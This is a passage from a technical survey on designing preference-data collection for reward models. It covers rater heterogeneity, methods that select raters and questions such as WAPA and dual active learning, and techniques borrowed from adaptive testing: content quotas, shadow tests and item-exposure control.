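Another option is to ask raters to rank three responses. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that finite pairwise data cannot identify hidden types of rater and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also argue for three-way preferences. This fits Aiyer and Shao's result, because any fixed number of repeated pairwise answers leaves some gaps too small to resolve.

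Even when raters' identities are known, each group must supply enough answers. Estimating a weight of 2 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 950 answers from a group if the options in each pair differ by one unit. A group that makes up 2% of raters would supply only 100 of 5,000 answers, which gives a standard error of about 0.31 for a single weight. That is far too few answers to fit thousands of weights separately for the group, so practical methods share most of the model between raters. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, for example, infers a short description of each user and feeds it to a common reward model. Sharing makes it feasible to model small groups, but the shared part can also be misspecified.

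A developer should decide on a richer model, such as one with separate weights for each group, before choosing the questions. In the example with two groups, pairs that differ by four units appear highly informative under the pooled reward, with a Fisher information of 3.4 per answer. Under a reward with separate group weights, the Fisher information is about 0.005, because each group's answer is almost certain in advance. A developer who selects pairs with the pooled reward and fits group weights afterwards would have used most of the questions to learn which group each rater belongs to, and would have learned little about how strongly each group holds its preference.

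Group labels also have to match the disagreement. Suppose the developer sorts raters by age, and 85% of the older raters like frankness while 15% dislike it. The fitted weight for the older raters is then 1.19 from small differences and 0.43 from large ones. The ratio is smaller than the threefold gap between 0.63 and 0.21, but it is the same problem inside a smaller group. Reweighting the answers to match the pool would make the figure representative of that pool, but the older raters would still get a single weight that describes none of them.

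## Choosing which raters are asked

Most labelling projects choose questions carefully but assign raters at random. The answers then mostly reflect majority views, as van der Meer, Falk and colleagues point out in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024). If 10% of the available raters belong to a minority, about 500 of 5,000 answers will come from them, whichever pairs the selection rule picks. That share depends on who signed up for the work, so it may not match the minority's share of the target population. A rule that also chooses the rater could correct the mismatch or make it worse.

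### Reliable raters and dissenting raters

Rules that choose raters often assume that some people answer more reliably than others. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater $j$ a rationality parameter $\beta_j \ge 0$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, j) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big).$$

A rater with $\beta = 0$ answers at random. If one response scores one point higher than the other, a rater with $\beta = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time and a rater with $\beta = 2$ picks it 88% of the time. The information in one answer becomes $\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. The algorithm uses the D-optimal criterion to choose the pair and the rater together.

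On a tied pair, the rater with $\beta = 2$ provides 16 times as much information as the rater with $\beta = 0.5$. On a pair with a score difference of 4, the less reliable rater provides about 20 times as much information as the more reliable one, who is almost certain to pick the better response. Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational rater is not always the most informative. In their simulation with 1,000 answers, the average error in the estimated weights was 3.30 with random selection, 2.16 when the algorithm chose only raters, 1.48 when it chose only pairs and 1.25 when it chose both.

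This model assumes that all raters share one reward and differ only in how closely they follow it. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes a rater who prefers the less valuable item as making a mistake. A rater with different values therefore seems to make many mistakes.

In the earlier example, 70% of raters give frankness a weight of +2 and 30% give it −2, and the pooled weight is 0.63 for pairs that differ by one unit. A majority rater picks the franker response 88% of the time, which implies a $\beta$ of about 3.2. A minority rater picks it 12% of the time. No $\beta \ge 0$ predicts a rate below 50%, so the best fit is $\beta = 0$, the same value as for someone who answers at random. The information formula then gives zero for any question to that rater, so the rule stops selecting minority raters. Their earlier answers also have no effect on the fit, and the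 reward comes to represent only the majority.

Allowing negative values doesn't solve this. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey lets $\beta$ be any real number, which would give the minority rater a value of about −3.2. Since the information depends on $\beta^2$, the rule would select minority raters as readily as majority raters, but the fit would count each minority vote for the cautious response as evidence that frankness is good.

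Real groups agree about many things, so their $\beta$ would usually shrink without reaching zero. If a rater sides with the pooled reward on 60% of pairs with a one-point difference, $\beta$ is 0.41. On a tied pair, that rater's answer carries about 4% as much information as one from a rater with $\beta = 2$. Liu and colleagues let $\beta$ vary by topic, which helps when someone judges legal answers well but music recommendations badly. But a group that dissents on one topic would then lose influence on that topic, where its answers matter most.

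They tested the method on PRISM, with raters sorted into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics. After 5,000 answers collected in batches of 50, the responses picked by the reward model had an average human rating of 69.7, compared with 68.7 under random selection. The main results pool all 14 groups, so they don't show whether the algorithm questioned some groups less or predicted their choices worse.

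*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) also estimates $\beta$ and weighs the information in an answer against its cost. If minority raters are more expensive to recruit, a low $\beta$ and a high price would both reduce their share of the questions. A safer measure of reliability is whether a rater answers nearly identical pairs consistently, because that doesn't depend on agreement with other raters.

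### Rules that look for different views

Van der Meer and colleagues choose raters for the opposite reason, to bring in minority views. In their method, one rule selects a text and another selects a single person to label it. They compared four ways of selecting the person:

- at random;
- the rater who has most often given the label that is rarest so far;
- the rater whose earlier texts are least like the new one;
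- the rater whose labelling history differs most from those of the other available raters.

They tested these on seven classification tasks with labels from real people. One task was to judge whether a chatbot's reply was safe, three concerned moral themes in tweets, and three aspects of hate speech. They scored the model against the majority label, as is usual, and also against each rater's own labels. They averaged the per-rater scores so that every rater counted equally, and separately reported scores for the 10% of raters whose labels the model predicted worst.

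The method worked best on chatbot safety, where each conversation had about 73 labels. For the worst-served 10%, the gap between predicted and actual labels (zero is a perfect match) was 0.37 when the rule picked the most unusual rater, 0.45 with random raters and 0.48 when the model trained on every label. But picking unusual raters increased the gap for the overall distribution of labels from 0.10 to 0.14 and overstated disagreement. Near the end of collection, the level of disagreement was about right for only 17% of conversations, compared with 64% for random raters.

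On the other six tasks, each text had only three or four labels, and choosing the rater made little difference. In the hate speech tasks, every method scored zero on one of the two measures for the worst-served 10%. The simulation could choose only among people who had already labelled the text. A live project could ask any available rater, so it might do better.

*Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) presents a method for choosing both questions and respondents in surveys that can reach only a few people per round. A language model predicts how each person would answer, and the algorithm picks the question that should most reduce total uncertainty across everyone. A neural network then uses demographics and past answers to place similar people close together. The algorithm divides them into clusters, questions the person at the centre of each, and predicts everyone else's answers.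 When 10% of people responded, this improved predictions on CES, an American election survey, by more than 12% in relative terms.

Clustering can bring in unusual respondents whom a small random sample would often miss. But small groups have little effect on which question the algorithm picks, because it scores each question by adding up the uncertainty removed about each person. A question that removes 0.3 bits of uncertainty about each of 90 people scores 27, while one that removes 1 bit about each of the other 10 scores 10. The algorithm may also attribute the majority's answers to dissenters whose recorded characteristics resemble the majority's.

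### Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), that makes the division of questions between people an explicit choice. WAPA collects human labels for 20% of comparisons and uses AI labels for the rest, which a model produces by predicting each person's preferences from a profile. Because these predictions are more accurate for some people than for others, the developer has to decide whose AI labels to correct with human ones.

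The quality of person $i$'s labels is

$$U_i = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\ \text{not asked}} \mathbb{E}\big(\hat p_{ij} - Y_{ij}\big)^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons for that person, $\hat p_{ij}$ is the AI's predicted chance that the person prefers the first response, and $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. A prediction of 0.9 adds an error of 0.81 if it turns out to be wrong, and a prediction of 0.5 always adds 0.25. A human label adds no error. WAPA chooses questions to maximise

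$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}, \qquad \rho \le 1,$$

with a logarithm replacing the power when $\rho = 0$. The main experiments set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5.

The weights $w_i$ in the formula let a developer favour a chosen group by giving its members $\gamma$ times the weight of other people. For example, a tutoring product might favour students who want guiding questions instead of short answers. The exponent $\rho$ controls how much priority goes to people whose labels are currently poor. With $\rho = 1$ and equal weights, $J$ is average quality plus a constant. With $\rho = -5$, a small improvement for someone whose quality is 0.75 counts about twice as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.90.

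The algorithm repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest estimated gain in $J$ and updates that person's $U_i$. Since nobody has answered yet, it estimates the gain using three other AI models. If their average prediction is $\mu$, the estimated error of the AI label is

$$(\hat p - \mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu).$$

This estimate fails when all the models misjudge a person in the same way. If $\hat p$ and $\mu$ are both 0.9 but the person firmly prefers the other response, the estimated error is 0.09 and the true error is 0.81.

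Ding and colleagues prove that maximising average quality can leave one group's needs unmet even if the budget could meet everyone's. Suppose two people have one comparison each and the budget covers one question. Label quality is 0.6 for person A and 0.3 for person B, and asking either person raises theirs to 1.0. The product needs a quality of 1.0 for A and only 0.3 for B. Asking A meets both needs, with an average of 0.65. Asking B gives a higher average of 0.8, so a rule that maximises the average asks B and leaves A's need unmet. They also prove that group weights always exist for which at least one optimal choice of questions meets every attainable need.

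In this example, maximising the average helps the person who was worse off. The theorem therefore concerns needs that a developer has set, and doesn't imply that maximising the average usually neglects the people the AI predicts worst.

The main experiments used four collections of 67 to 77 synthetic personas from Africa, Asia, North America and Europe. A language model supplied the personas' preferences. The table gives quality as a percentage, averaged over the four collections, with every persona weighted equally and $\rho = 1$. For the last column, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the labels and tested its predictions on new comparisons for the same personas.

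| Rule for choosing the 20% | All personas, labels | Worst-served 10%, labels | Worst-served 10%, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.6 | 77.5 | 78.4 |
| Active preference learning (Muldrew and colleagues) | 82.6 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| Random | 85.3 | 82.0 | 79.4 |
| Entropy | 86.5 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| BAL-PM | 86.7 | 83.2 | 79.7 |
| WAPA | 90.1 | 87.4 | 80.7 |
| Human labels for everything | 100 | 100 | 81.5 |

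Compared with random selection, entropy improved the labels by 1.2 points on average but by only 0.2 points for the worst-served 10%. When the researchers tested the trained models on personas left out of training, entropy gave a slightly higher average than random selection in all four collections, and a slightly lower score for the worst-served 10% in all four. These differences are weak evidence because they were at most a quarter of a point and came from one training run per rule. They do match the concern that the average can rise while results get worse for some people.

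Active preference learning did badly here partly because it selects comparisons with large predicted margins, where the AI labels may already be right. The researchers also ran it as a single batch, although its designers intended repeated rounds.

Most of WAPA's advantage on these personas came from finding errors in the AI labels, since the table's version gives nobody priority. Changing $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised label quality for the worst-served 10% by at most 0.3 points. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas, with $\rho = 1$, gave that group over a third of the questions and raised its label quality by 9 to 10 points, but label quality fell both on average and for the worst-served 10%.

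The trained model also takes each persona's profile as input, so it can learn different preferences for different people. A single reward shared by everyone can't represent these differences, so better labels for a minority might improve it less.

### Evidence from real people

Ding and colleagues also tested label quality on OpinionQA, using real survey answers from 3,130 Americans in four regions who had each answered the same 30 multiple-choice questions. One adaptive rule selected the questions on which the three AI models disagreed most. Compared with random selection, it raised average quality in every region by about half a point to one point, but lowered quality for the worst-served 10% by 0.8 to 2.3 points. This is probably partly because random selection gives each person about six human labels, whereas a targeted rule can give some people many more and others almost none.

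Entropy also did worse than random selection for the worst-served 10% in three of the four regions. WAPA did better than random selection on both measures in all four regions. Its priority terms also helped more than they had with the synthetic personas. Setting $\gamma = 2$ and $\rho = -5$ raised quality for the worst-served 10% by a further 0.9 to 3.3 points and lowered the average by about 0.4. The researchers did not train a model on these answers, so it is unknown whether the losses or gains would persist after training.

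Van der Meer and colleagues trained models on real people's labels and compared uncertainty sampling with random selection of texts. When every available rater labelled each selected text, the score for the worst-served 10% of raters on chatbot safety was 13.3 out of 100 with random selection and 11.7 with uncertainty sampling. For tweets about care, the scores were 39.2 and 35.7. But the gap between predicted and actual labels was nearly the same for both methods, so these results are only weak evidence that uncertainty sampling does harm.

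*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) gave the model a separate output for each rater and let it choose both the text and the person who would label it. With about 30% of the labels, the model came close to the results of training on all of them on two hate speech datasets. Selecting the individual raters whose answers were hardest to predict worked well on a dataset with 18 raters but not on one with six. The paper averaged the results over raters and didn't compare groups of raters.

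None of these results comes from a direct test, which would compare reward models trained on uncertain pairs with ones trained on random pairs, using real raters and reporting accuracy separately for each group. The closest evidence, from OpinionQA, suggests that selecting uncertain questions can help the average person at the expense of the people the AI already predicts worst.

### Dividing the questions between groups

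The best way to divide questions among raters depends on what the reward should represent, so a planner has to decide that before choosing raters. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey lists average preferences, the preferences of a subgroup, personal preferences and a robust compromise as possible targets.

Suppose three groups make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the target population, and the planner can collect 5,000 answers. Dividing the answers by population gives the groups 4,500, 400 and 100. If each group's weight on frankness is about 2 in magnitude and the pairs it sees differ by one unit of frankness, the standard errors of the weights are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.31. Dividing the answers equally gives each group about 1,667 answers and a standard error of 0.08. This makes the estimate of the smallest group's weight about four times as precise, but raises the standard error of the population average from 0.04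 to 0.07. About 2,000 answers divided by population would estimate that average as precisely as 5,000 divided equally.

Population shares therefore suit a developer who needs only the average, but equal shares are better for learning what each group prefers. With equal shares, the 2% group supplies a third of the answers, which can distort a single pooled reward if the developer doesn't correct for it. Fitting separate weights for each group avoids this.

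Giving priority to the worst-served groups makes sense when the product has to work acceptably for everyone. It requires a reliable estimate of how well the model predicts each group's answers, which isn't possible when a group has given very few. Extra questions may also do little good if the model predicts a group badly because its members answer inconsistently or disagree with one another. A reasonable plan is to collect a minimum number of answers from each group, such as 500 in this example, which gives a standard error of about 0.14. The planner can then direct the remaining questions to groups for which the model's accuracy on randomly chosen pairs is low and still improving.

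## Keeping topics and value dimensions in balance

Even with the right raters, a selection rule can select most of its questions from one topic, a problem test designers know well. Suppose the geometry items in a maths test have a discrimination of 2 and the arithmetic items a discrimination of 1. A geometry item whose difficulty is one point away from the examinee's ability is still more informative than the best arithmetic item. A rule that maximises information will therefore keep picking geometry as long as the pool has geometry items within a point of the examinee's ability.

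Uneven topic coverage would do no harm if the model were right, because the model assumes that every item measures the same ability. Designers don't fully trust that assumption. They use content balancing, which makes every test cover set topics in set proportions, partly in case the model is misspecified. Leung, Chang and Hau (2003), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, point out that a 28-item maths test would not be valid if one student got only arithmetic and another only geometry.

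The imbalance can be large. Stocking and Swanson (1993), in *A Method for Severely Constrained Item Selection in Adaptive Testing*, simulated a 27-item verbal test with a pool of 518 items. With almost no content rules, the average test had 0.9 analogy questions instead of the six that the test's specialists wanted, and 9.5 sentence completions instead of five.

### Quotas, weighted deviations and shadow tests

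The simplest remedy is the quota rule of Kingsbury and Zara. After each answer, the program finds the topic whose share of the test so far is furthest below its target and picks the most informative item from that topic. Leung and colleagues compared this rule with two variants, one that draws the next topic at random according to the targets and one that allows any topic whose quota isn't full. Across 5,000 simulated examinees and 28 items, the correlation between true and estimated ability was between 0.973 and 0.975 for all three, under the looser of two limits on how often an item could appear. The choice of variant hardly affects precision, but the comparison didn't include an unbalanced test, so it can't show how much balancing itself reduces precision.

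Quotas work only if each item belongs to exactly one topic. Stocking and Swanson's specialists cared about 41 features of items and reading passages, and splitting the pool by every combination would have left very few items in each part. Another option is to assemble small balanced bundles of items in advance and adaptively choose only which bundle comes next. Stocking and Swanson cite a comparison in which bundles needed four to ten times as many items as quotas did to reach the same precision.

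Their own weighted-deviations method turns each content rule into a penalty. For every unused item, the program calculates how far the test would fall short of or exceed each limit if it included that item. It then picks the item with the smallest value of

$$\sum_j w_j\,(\text{shortfall}_j + \text{excess}_j) + w_I\,(\text{target information} - \text{information}).$$

The information target is set too high to reach, so more information always lowers the penalty. In the verbal test, the most important limits had a weight of 20 and information had a weight of 15. Breaking one of those limits by one item therefore added as much to the penalty as losing 1.33 units of information.

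The test's reliability was 0.94 with few rules in force and 0.91 with all of them, including the rules against overlapping items. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between examinees. By the standard formula relating reliability to length, the balanced test would need about 42 items instead of 27 to reach 0.94.

Even then, tests broke some of the limits. Each test was supposed to include one or two antonym questions about human relations, but about 65% of a typical population would have got a different number. Many examinees of above-average ability got three or four. This happened when a content feature was correlated with difficulty. Reward data could have the same weakness if, for example, the comparisons predicted to be closest were mostly about one topic.

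Van der Linden's shadow test treats the limits as fixed. Before each item, the program

1. assembles a complete test that includes every item already asked, obeys every limit and has the most information at the current ability estimate;
2. asks the most informative new item in that test;
3. updates the estimate, returns the other unused items to the pool and starts again.

Every plan is a valid test, so the test the examinee ends up taking is valid too. Van der Linden (2005), in *Capitalization on item calibration error in computer adaptive testing*, compared the two approaches on an adaptive version of the US Law School Admission Test. Weighted deviations broke some of the limits and gave ability estimates with more bias and error. *Constructing Shadow Tests in Variable-Length Adaptive Testing* extends the method to tests with no fixed length, and again finds it better than other ways of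 balancing content.

### Personality tests made of paired statements

The kind of test most similar to reward learning is a personality test in which people choose which of two statements describes them better. Designers use pairs because a job applicant who rates statements one at a time can agree with all the flattering ones. Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive Testing with Multidimensional Pairwise Preference Items*, simulated adaptive tests of this kind with up to 25 traits and found gains in accuracy similar to those of ordinary adaptive tests. A field test with 15 traits also produced the pattern of correlations they expected.

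More than two million applicants to the US armed forces have taken a test built on this research. Drasgow, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2023), in *Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS) Pre-Implementation Documentation*, describe a version with 17 traits, 170 scored pairs and 40 to 50 statements per trait. Its designers first write a blueprint, which lists the traits that may meet in a pair and how often. For each entry in the blueprint, the program

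1. forms all the allowed pairs of statements about those two traits, leaving out any whose statements differ too much in social desirability or extremity;
2. calculates the information in each pair at the person's current trait estimates;
3. picks at random among the pairs with at least 70% of the highest information;
4. records the choice and updates the estimates.

The blueprint controls how often each trait appears and which traits it is paired with. The opening pairs link the 13 main traits in a ring, so each trait is paired with two others and the program can estimate scores early. Of the 170 pairs, 32 compare two statements about the same trait. Without such pairs, someone who is very orderly and fairly sociable could make the same choices as someone who is fairly orderly and not very sociable, because both are more orderly than sociable. Stark, Chernyshenko and Drasgow (2005), in *An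 IRT Approach to Constructing and Scoring Pairwise Preference Items*, found in simulations that making about 15% of pairs same-trait is enough for accurate estimates.

If every comparison pair trades one unit of frankness against one unit of warmth, a reward model may not learn how much raters value each quality. Weights of 3 for frankness and 2 for warmth predict the same choices as weights of 2 and 1, with 73% of raters picking the franker response. A pair that differs only by one unit of frankness can distinguish the two sets of weights, because the first predicts that 95% of raters will pick the franker response and the second predicts 88%. A collection plan should therefore reserve some questions for pairs that differ in only one quality.

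If the franker of two responses is also much better written, raters may choose it for its writing, and the developer will learn little from their choices about how much they value frankness. The developer can limit this problem by pairing responses of similar overall quality, which is equivalent to matching statements on social desirability.

The benefit of adaptive questions may be smaller than the simulations suggest. According to Drasgow and colleagues' summary of the 2012 simulations, an adaptive test can match a test of randomly selected pairs that is twice as long. But random pairs are a weak baseline. Lin, Brown and Williams (2022), in *Multidimensional Forced-Choice CAT With Dominance Items*, gave 1,440 people 120 pairs of adjectives covering six traits. Some got adaptive pairs and others got a fixed set optimised for an average person. Adaptive selection improved precision overall,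 but had no notable advantage at shorter test lengths. A reward developer should therefore consider a fixed set of pairs chosen for both balance and information, which also prevents errors in early answers from affecting which questions come later.

### A quota for reward data

To apply a quota to reward data, a developer needs each pair labeled by topic and by the value dimension it mainly tests. Here is an invented pool of nine pairs, with the information that the current reward model assigns to each.

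| Pair | Topic | Value dimension | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | medical | frankness | 0.90 |
| B | medical | frankness | 0.85 |
| C | medical | frankness | 0.80 |
| D | medical | frankness | 0.75 |
| E | medical | caution | 0.70 |
| F | tax | frankness | 0.50 |
| G | tax | caution | 0.40 |
| H | mourning | frankness | 0.30 |
| I | mourning | caution | 0.25 |

The developer can ask five questions. If the information values stay the same between answers, a rule based only on information picks questions A to E, which are all medical and have a total value of 4.00. Suppose the targets are 40% medical, 40% tax and 20% mourning. The quota rule then proceeds as follows, using information to break ties. Each shortfall is the target minus the share so far, in percentage points.

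| Question | Medical shortfall | Tax shortfall | Mourning shortfall | Pair chosen | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 | A | 0.90 |
| 2 | −60 | 40 | 20 | F | 0.50 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 20 | H | 0.30 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | −13 | B | 0.85 |
| 5 | −10 | 15 | −5 | G | 0.40 |

The total with the quota is 2.95, which is 26% less information than the 4.00 without it. If all the information concerned a single weight, the standard error would be 16% larger. These figures overstate the loss, because the 4.00 includes medical answers as evidence about mourning. If people judge frankness differently in the two settings, we can't learn what mourners prefer from five medical answers.

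Four of the five chosen pairs test frankness. Suppose the developer also wants exactly three pairs on frankness and two on caution. The quota rule reaches its frankness limit after A, F and H, so it has to finish with E and G, for a total of 2.80. A shadow test plans all five questions together and selects A, B, F, G and I, for a total of 2.90. It uses a slightly less informative mourning pair so that it can include B. Looking ahead makes little difference here, but matters more as the number of targets grows.

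A quota restores the right proportions only for the features it counts. In the earlier example of two groups who disagreed about frankness, uncertainty sampling inflated the pooled weight by selecting only pairs with small differences. It would do the same within each topic, so a topic quota would not help. A quota that kept the pool's even split between small and large differences would restore the representative weight.

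### Who sets the targets

If a developer sets no targets, the selection formula determines the balance. Besides D-optimal selection, the Stanford slides describe A-optimal selection, which minimises the average variance of the weights, and E-optimal selection, which improves the worst estimate. Suppose each topic has its own weight, and an answer about medicine gives 0.9 units of information about its weight while an answer about mourning gives 0.3. Over a long collection, D-optimal selection splits the questions equally between the two topics. A-optimal selection produces 1.7 times as many questions about mourning as about medicine, and E-optimal selection produces three times as many. None of these ratios depends on how many users are in mourning or how much harm a bad response from the model would do. The prompt-diversity term in BAL-PM also spreads questions out without a target.

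In testing, specific people are responsible for these decisions. Stocking and Swanson's specialists wrote the limits and adjusted the weights through repeated simulations, and staff at the US Army Research Institute decided which traits could be paired in the military personality test. Reward developers could assign these decisions to someone who knows how people use the product, and should record the targets before they start collecting data.

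The simplest target is the pool's own mix of topics. Matching it removes the topic imbalance that the selection rule would otherwise add, but it is a poor choice if the pool doesn't resemble the prompts the product will receive, or if a rare topic is unusually important. If the developer deliberately asks more about a rare topic, the fit has to correct for the oversampling, or the model needs separate weights for each topic. The mix of topics can even reverse the sign of a weight, as in the example of medical and mourning prompts, so a developer should refit the reward under several reasonable sets of targets and check which rankings change.

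### When the labels are wrong

A program can meet every quota and still miss a topic if the labels are wrong. Suppose 2% of a million pairs concern mourning. A classifier finds 90% of these, but also mislabels 2% of the other pairs as mourning. The label then covers 18,000 pairs about mourning and 19,600 about something else, although the classifier is right about 97.8% of the pool. Of 100 questions drawn at random from the pairs with this label, only about 48 will concern mourning. An adaptive rule could do worse and fill the entire quota with mislabelled pairs if, for example, most of those pairs are medical and are more informative. People should therefore check a random sample of the questions that the rule selected under each label.

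Value dimensions are probably harder to label than topics. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge which of two responses better expressed a given value, and checked its answers against 120 comparisons they had labelled by hand. It was right 85.8% of the time on traditional versus secular-rational values, which contrast religion and custom with reason and social change. It was right 78.3% of the time on survival versus self-expression values, which contrast security with personal autonomy.

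### Values missing from the pool

Better labels can't help if no response in the pool expresses a value. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, the two responses in a pair never differ in this respect, so the developer can't learn the weight on faith from users' answers under any selection rule.

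To test how common this problem is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They showed each person 20 everyday prompts with four responses, three of which came from a hand-picked set that covered both ends of a value dimension and a balanced middle. Within every country, people varied widely in which values they preferred. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. By the researchers' measure, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

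Sampling more responses in the usual way helped little. Four responses drawn independently from one model included at least one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Making the sampling more random did not reliably increase the variety of values.

A rare value is easier to handle than a missing one. If 15% of 10,000 prompts have a traditional response, a quota can draw on those 1,500 for that contrast, whereas a random sample of 500 would include only about 75. But the quota could skew the mix of topics if traditional responses appear mainly on a few subjects.

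The researchers addressed the problem by asking a single model for four responses at once and instructing it to make them represent diverse values. This raised coverage of traditional values to 60% and of survival values to 53%, although the instruction named neither. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

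To find out whether the contrast helps a model learn, they built three datasets from the PRISM prompts. One used independent responses from Llama 3.3, one used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and one used contrasting responses from Llama 3.3 alone. GPT-4o chose the preferred response according to one value at a time. Models fine-tuned on either set of independent responses beat the original model on that value only about as often as chance. Models fine-tuned on the contrasting responses won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the final results, so the exact win rates depend on how it interprets each value. But it did both jobs for all three datasets, which makes the comparison between them convincing.

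Contrasting responses can create a new problem for a single reward shared by everyone, because they tend to differ a lot, and large differences shrink the pooled weight when raters disagree. A developer who uses them should record which rater made each choice. Zhang and colleagues did so in Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons collected using contrasting responses. The median rater made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. For the opening question of each conversation, raters saw three contrasting responses and one ordinary response from Llama, so the data also show how often people prefer what the model would normally write.

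## Limiting how often the same pairs are used

Topic quotas control how many questions each topic gets, but a selection rule can still fill a topic's whole quota with near-copies of one pair. Test designers have the same problem with individual items, and their methods for limiting it are known as exposure control.

### Why a few items dominate

An item with a discrimination of 2 provides up to 1.0 unit of information, while one with a discrimination of 0.5 provides at most 0.06. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* (Han, 2018) gives an example with four items in which the least discriminating item is less informative than at least one of the others at every ability level, so a rule that maximises information will never select it.

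*Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing* (Eggen, 2001) simulated a maths test that decides whether someone has mastered a certain level. The bank had 680 items, and tests used 27.6 of them on average. The most popular item appeared in 68% of tests, and 19 items appeared in more than 40%. Two-thirds of the items never appeared, although about 100 of those were too hard for this test. Random selection used the items evenly, but tests then needed 33.7 items on average and reached the right decision 91% of the time instead of 95%.

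Item use was even more concentrated when the program picked the items that were most informative at the pass mark, regardless of the examinee's estimated ability. Every examinee got the same items in the same order, and 90% of the bank went unused. Reward learning resembles this version because one reward model usually ranks the pool of questions for all raters. But a test item stays useful because one examinee's answer reveals nothing about the next examinee, whereas each answer in reward learning makes similar questions less useful. Uncertainty sampling may still keep selecting those questions.

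### Methods of exposure control

Sympson and Hetter's method, from 1985, gives each item a probability $k_i$ that the program will actually ask it after the selection rule has picked it. To set these probabilities, as Eggen describes, designers

1. choose a maximum rate of use $r$, such as 0.35, and set every $k_i$ to 1;
2. simulate about 1,000 tests and record how often the rule selects each item, $P_i(S)$, and how often the program asks it;
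3. set $k_i = r/P_i(S)$ for items selected more often than $r$, and $k_i = 1$ for the rest;
4. raise the highest values to 1 if necessary, so that there are always enough items for a full test;
5. repeat steps 2 to 4 until the most-used item appears at a rate of about $r$.

With a cap of 0.35, an item that the rule selects in 70% of tests gets a $k_i$ of 0.5. When the rule selects that item in a live test, the program asks it half the time and otherwise moves to the next best item. Designers have to repeat the simulation because blocking the most frequently selected items means others are selected more often.

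A cap of 0.35 lengthened the average test in Eggen's study from 27.6 to 27.9 items, and a cap of 0.25 lengthened it to 28.4. But the caps barely increased the use of rarely chosen items, because the program replaced blocked items with the next most informative ones.

Kingsbury and Zara suggested picking each item at random from the few most informative ones, much as the military personality test does with its pairs. In Han's simulations of 20-item tests from a pool of 400, this method did not seriously reduce precision, but the most popular items still appeared far too often.

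Chang and Ying's 1999 stratification method saves highly discriminating items for later in the test. Such items are very informative only near their difficulty. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides 0.07 units of information about a test-taker whose ability is two points from the item's difficulty, less than the 0.10 from an item with a discrimination of 1. The ability estimate can easily be that far off early in a test. The method therefore sorts items into groups by discrimination and works through the groups, starting with the lowest. Within each group, the program picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate.

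This works poorly if harder items also tend to be more discriminating, because the groups then differ in difficulty. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea (2006), in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated an item bank with this correlation and found that balancing difficulty across the groups made item use about 74% less uneven. A developer who stratifies comparison pairs should also balance topics across the groups.

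*Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations* (Lim and Han, 2025) measured the drawbacks of stratification in a simulated licensing exam with a pool of 360 items. Each test ended when the standard error reached 0.2, with a minimum of 32 items and a maximum of 48. The table shows Lim and Han's results alongside Eggen's. The two simulations used different item banks and stopping rules, so only rows from the same simulation are comparable.

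| Simulation | Method | Average test length | Items never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggen | most informative item | 27.6 | 67% |
| Eggen | Sympson–Hetter, cap of 0.35 | 27.9 | 64% |
| Eggen | progressive | 28.0 | 13% |
| Eggen | progressive with cap of 0.35 | 28.6 | 11% |
| Lim and Han | most informative item | 33.7 | 36% |
| Lim and Han | stratification | 41.1 | 20% |
| Lim and Han | stratification, random choice among the best few | 41.2 | 19% |
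| Lim and Han | the same, with two non-overlapping test plans | 42.5 | 5% |

Stratification reduced the information per item by 24% in Lim and Han's simulation, but *a-Stratified Computerized Adaptive Testing in the Presence of Calibration Error* reports only a small loss of precision, which becomes negligible in a 40-item test. Gu, Ling and Qu (2019), in *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, note that stratification can use too few highly discriminating items late in the test, and that drawing more from the top groups improves precision. This shortage may explain Lim and Han's larger loss, since their program took 26 of the first 32 items from the two lower groups.

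The progressive method in the table mixes chance with information. It ranks items by

$$(1-s)R_i + sI_i,$$

where $I_i$ is the item's information, $R_i$ is a random number between zero and the highest information available, and $s$ rises from 0 to 1 during the test. Selection is random at first and depends increasingly on information. In Eggen's simulation this brought most of the bank into use for less than half an extra item per test, though the most popular item still appeared in 56% of tests. Adding the cap reduced that to 28%.

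### Secrecy and overestimated items

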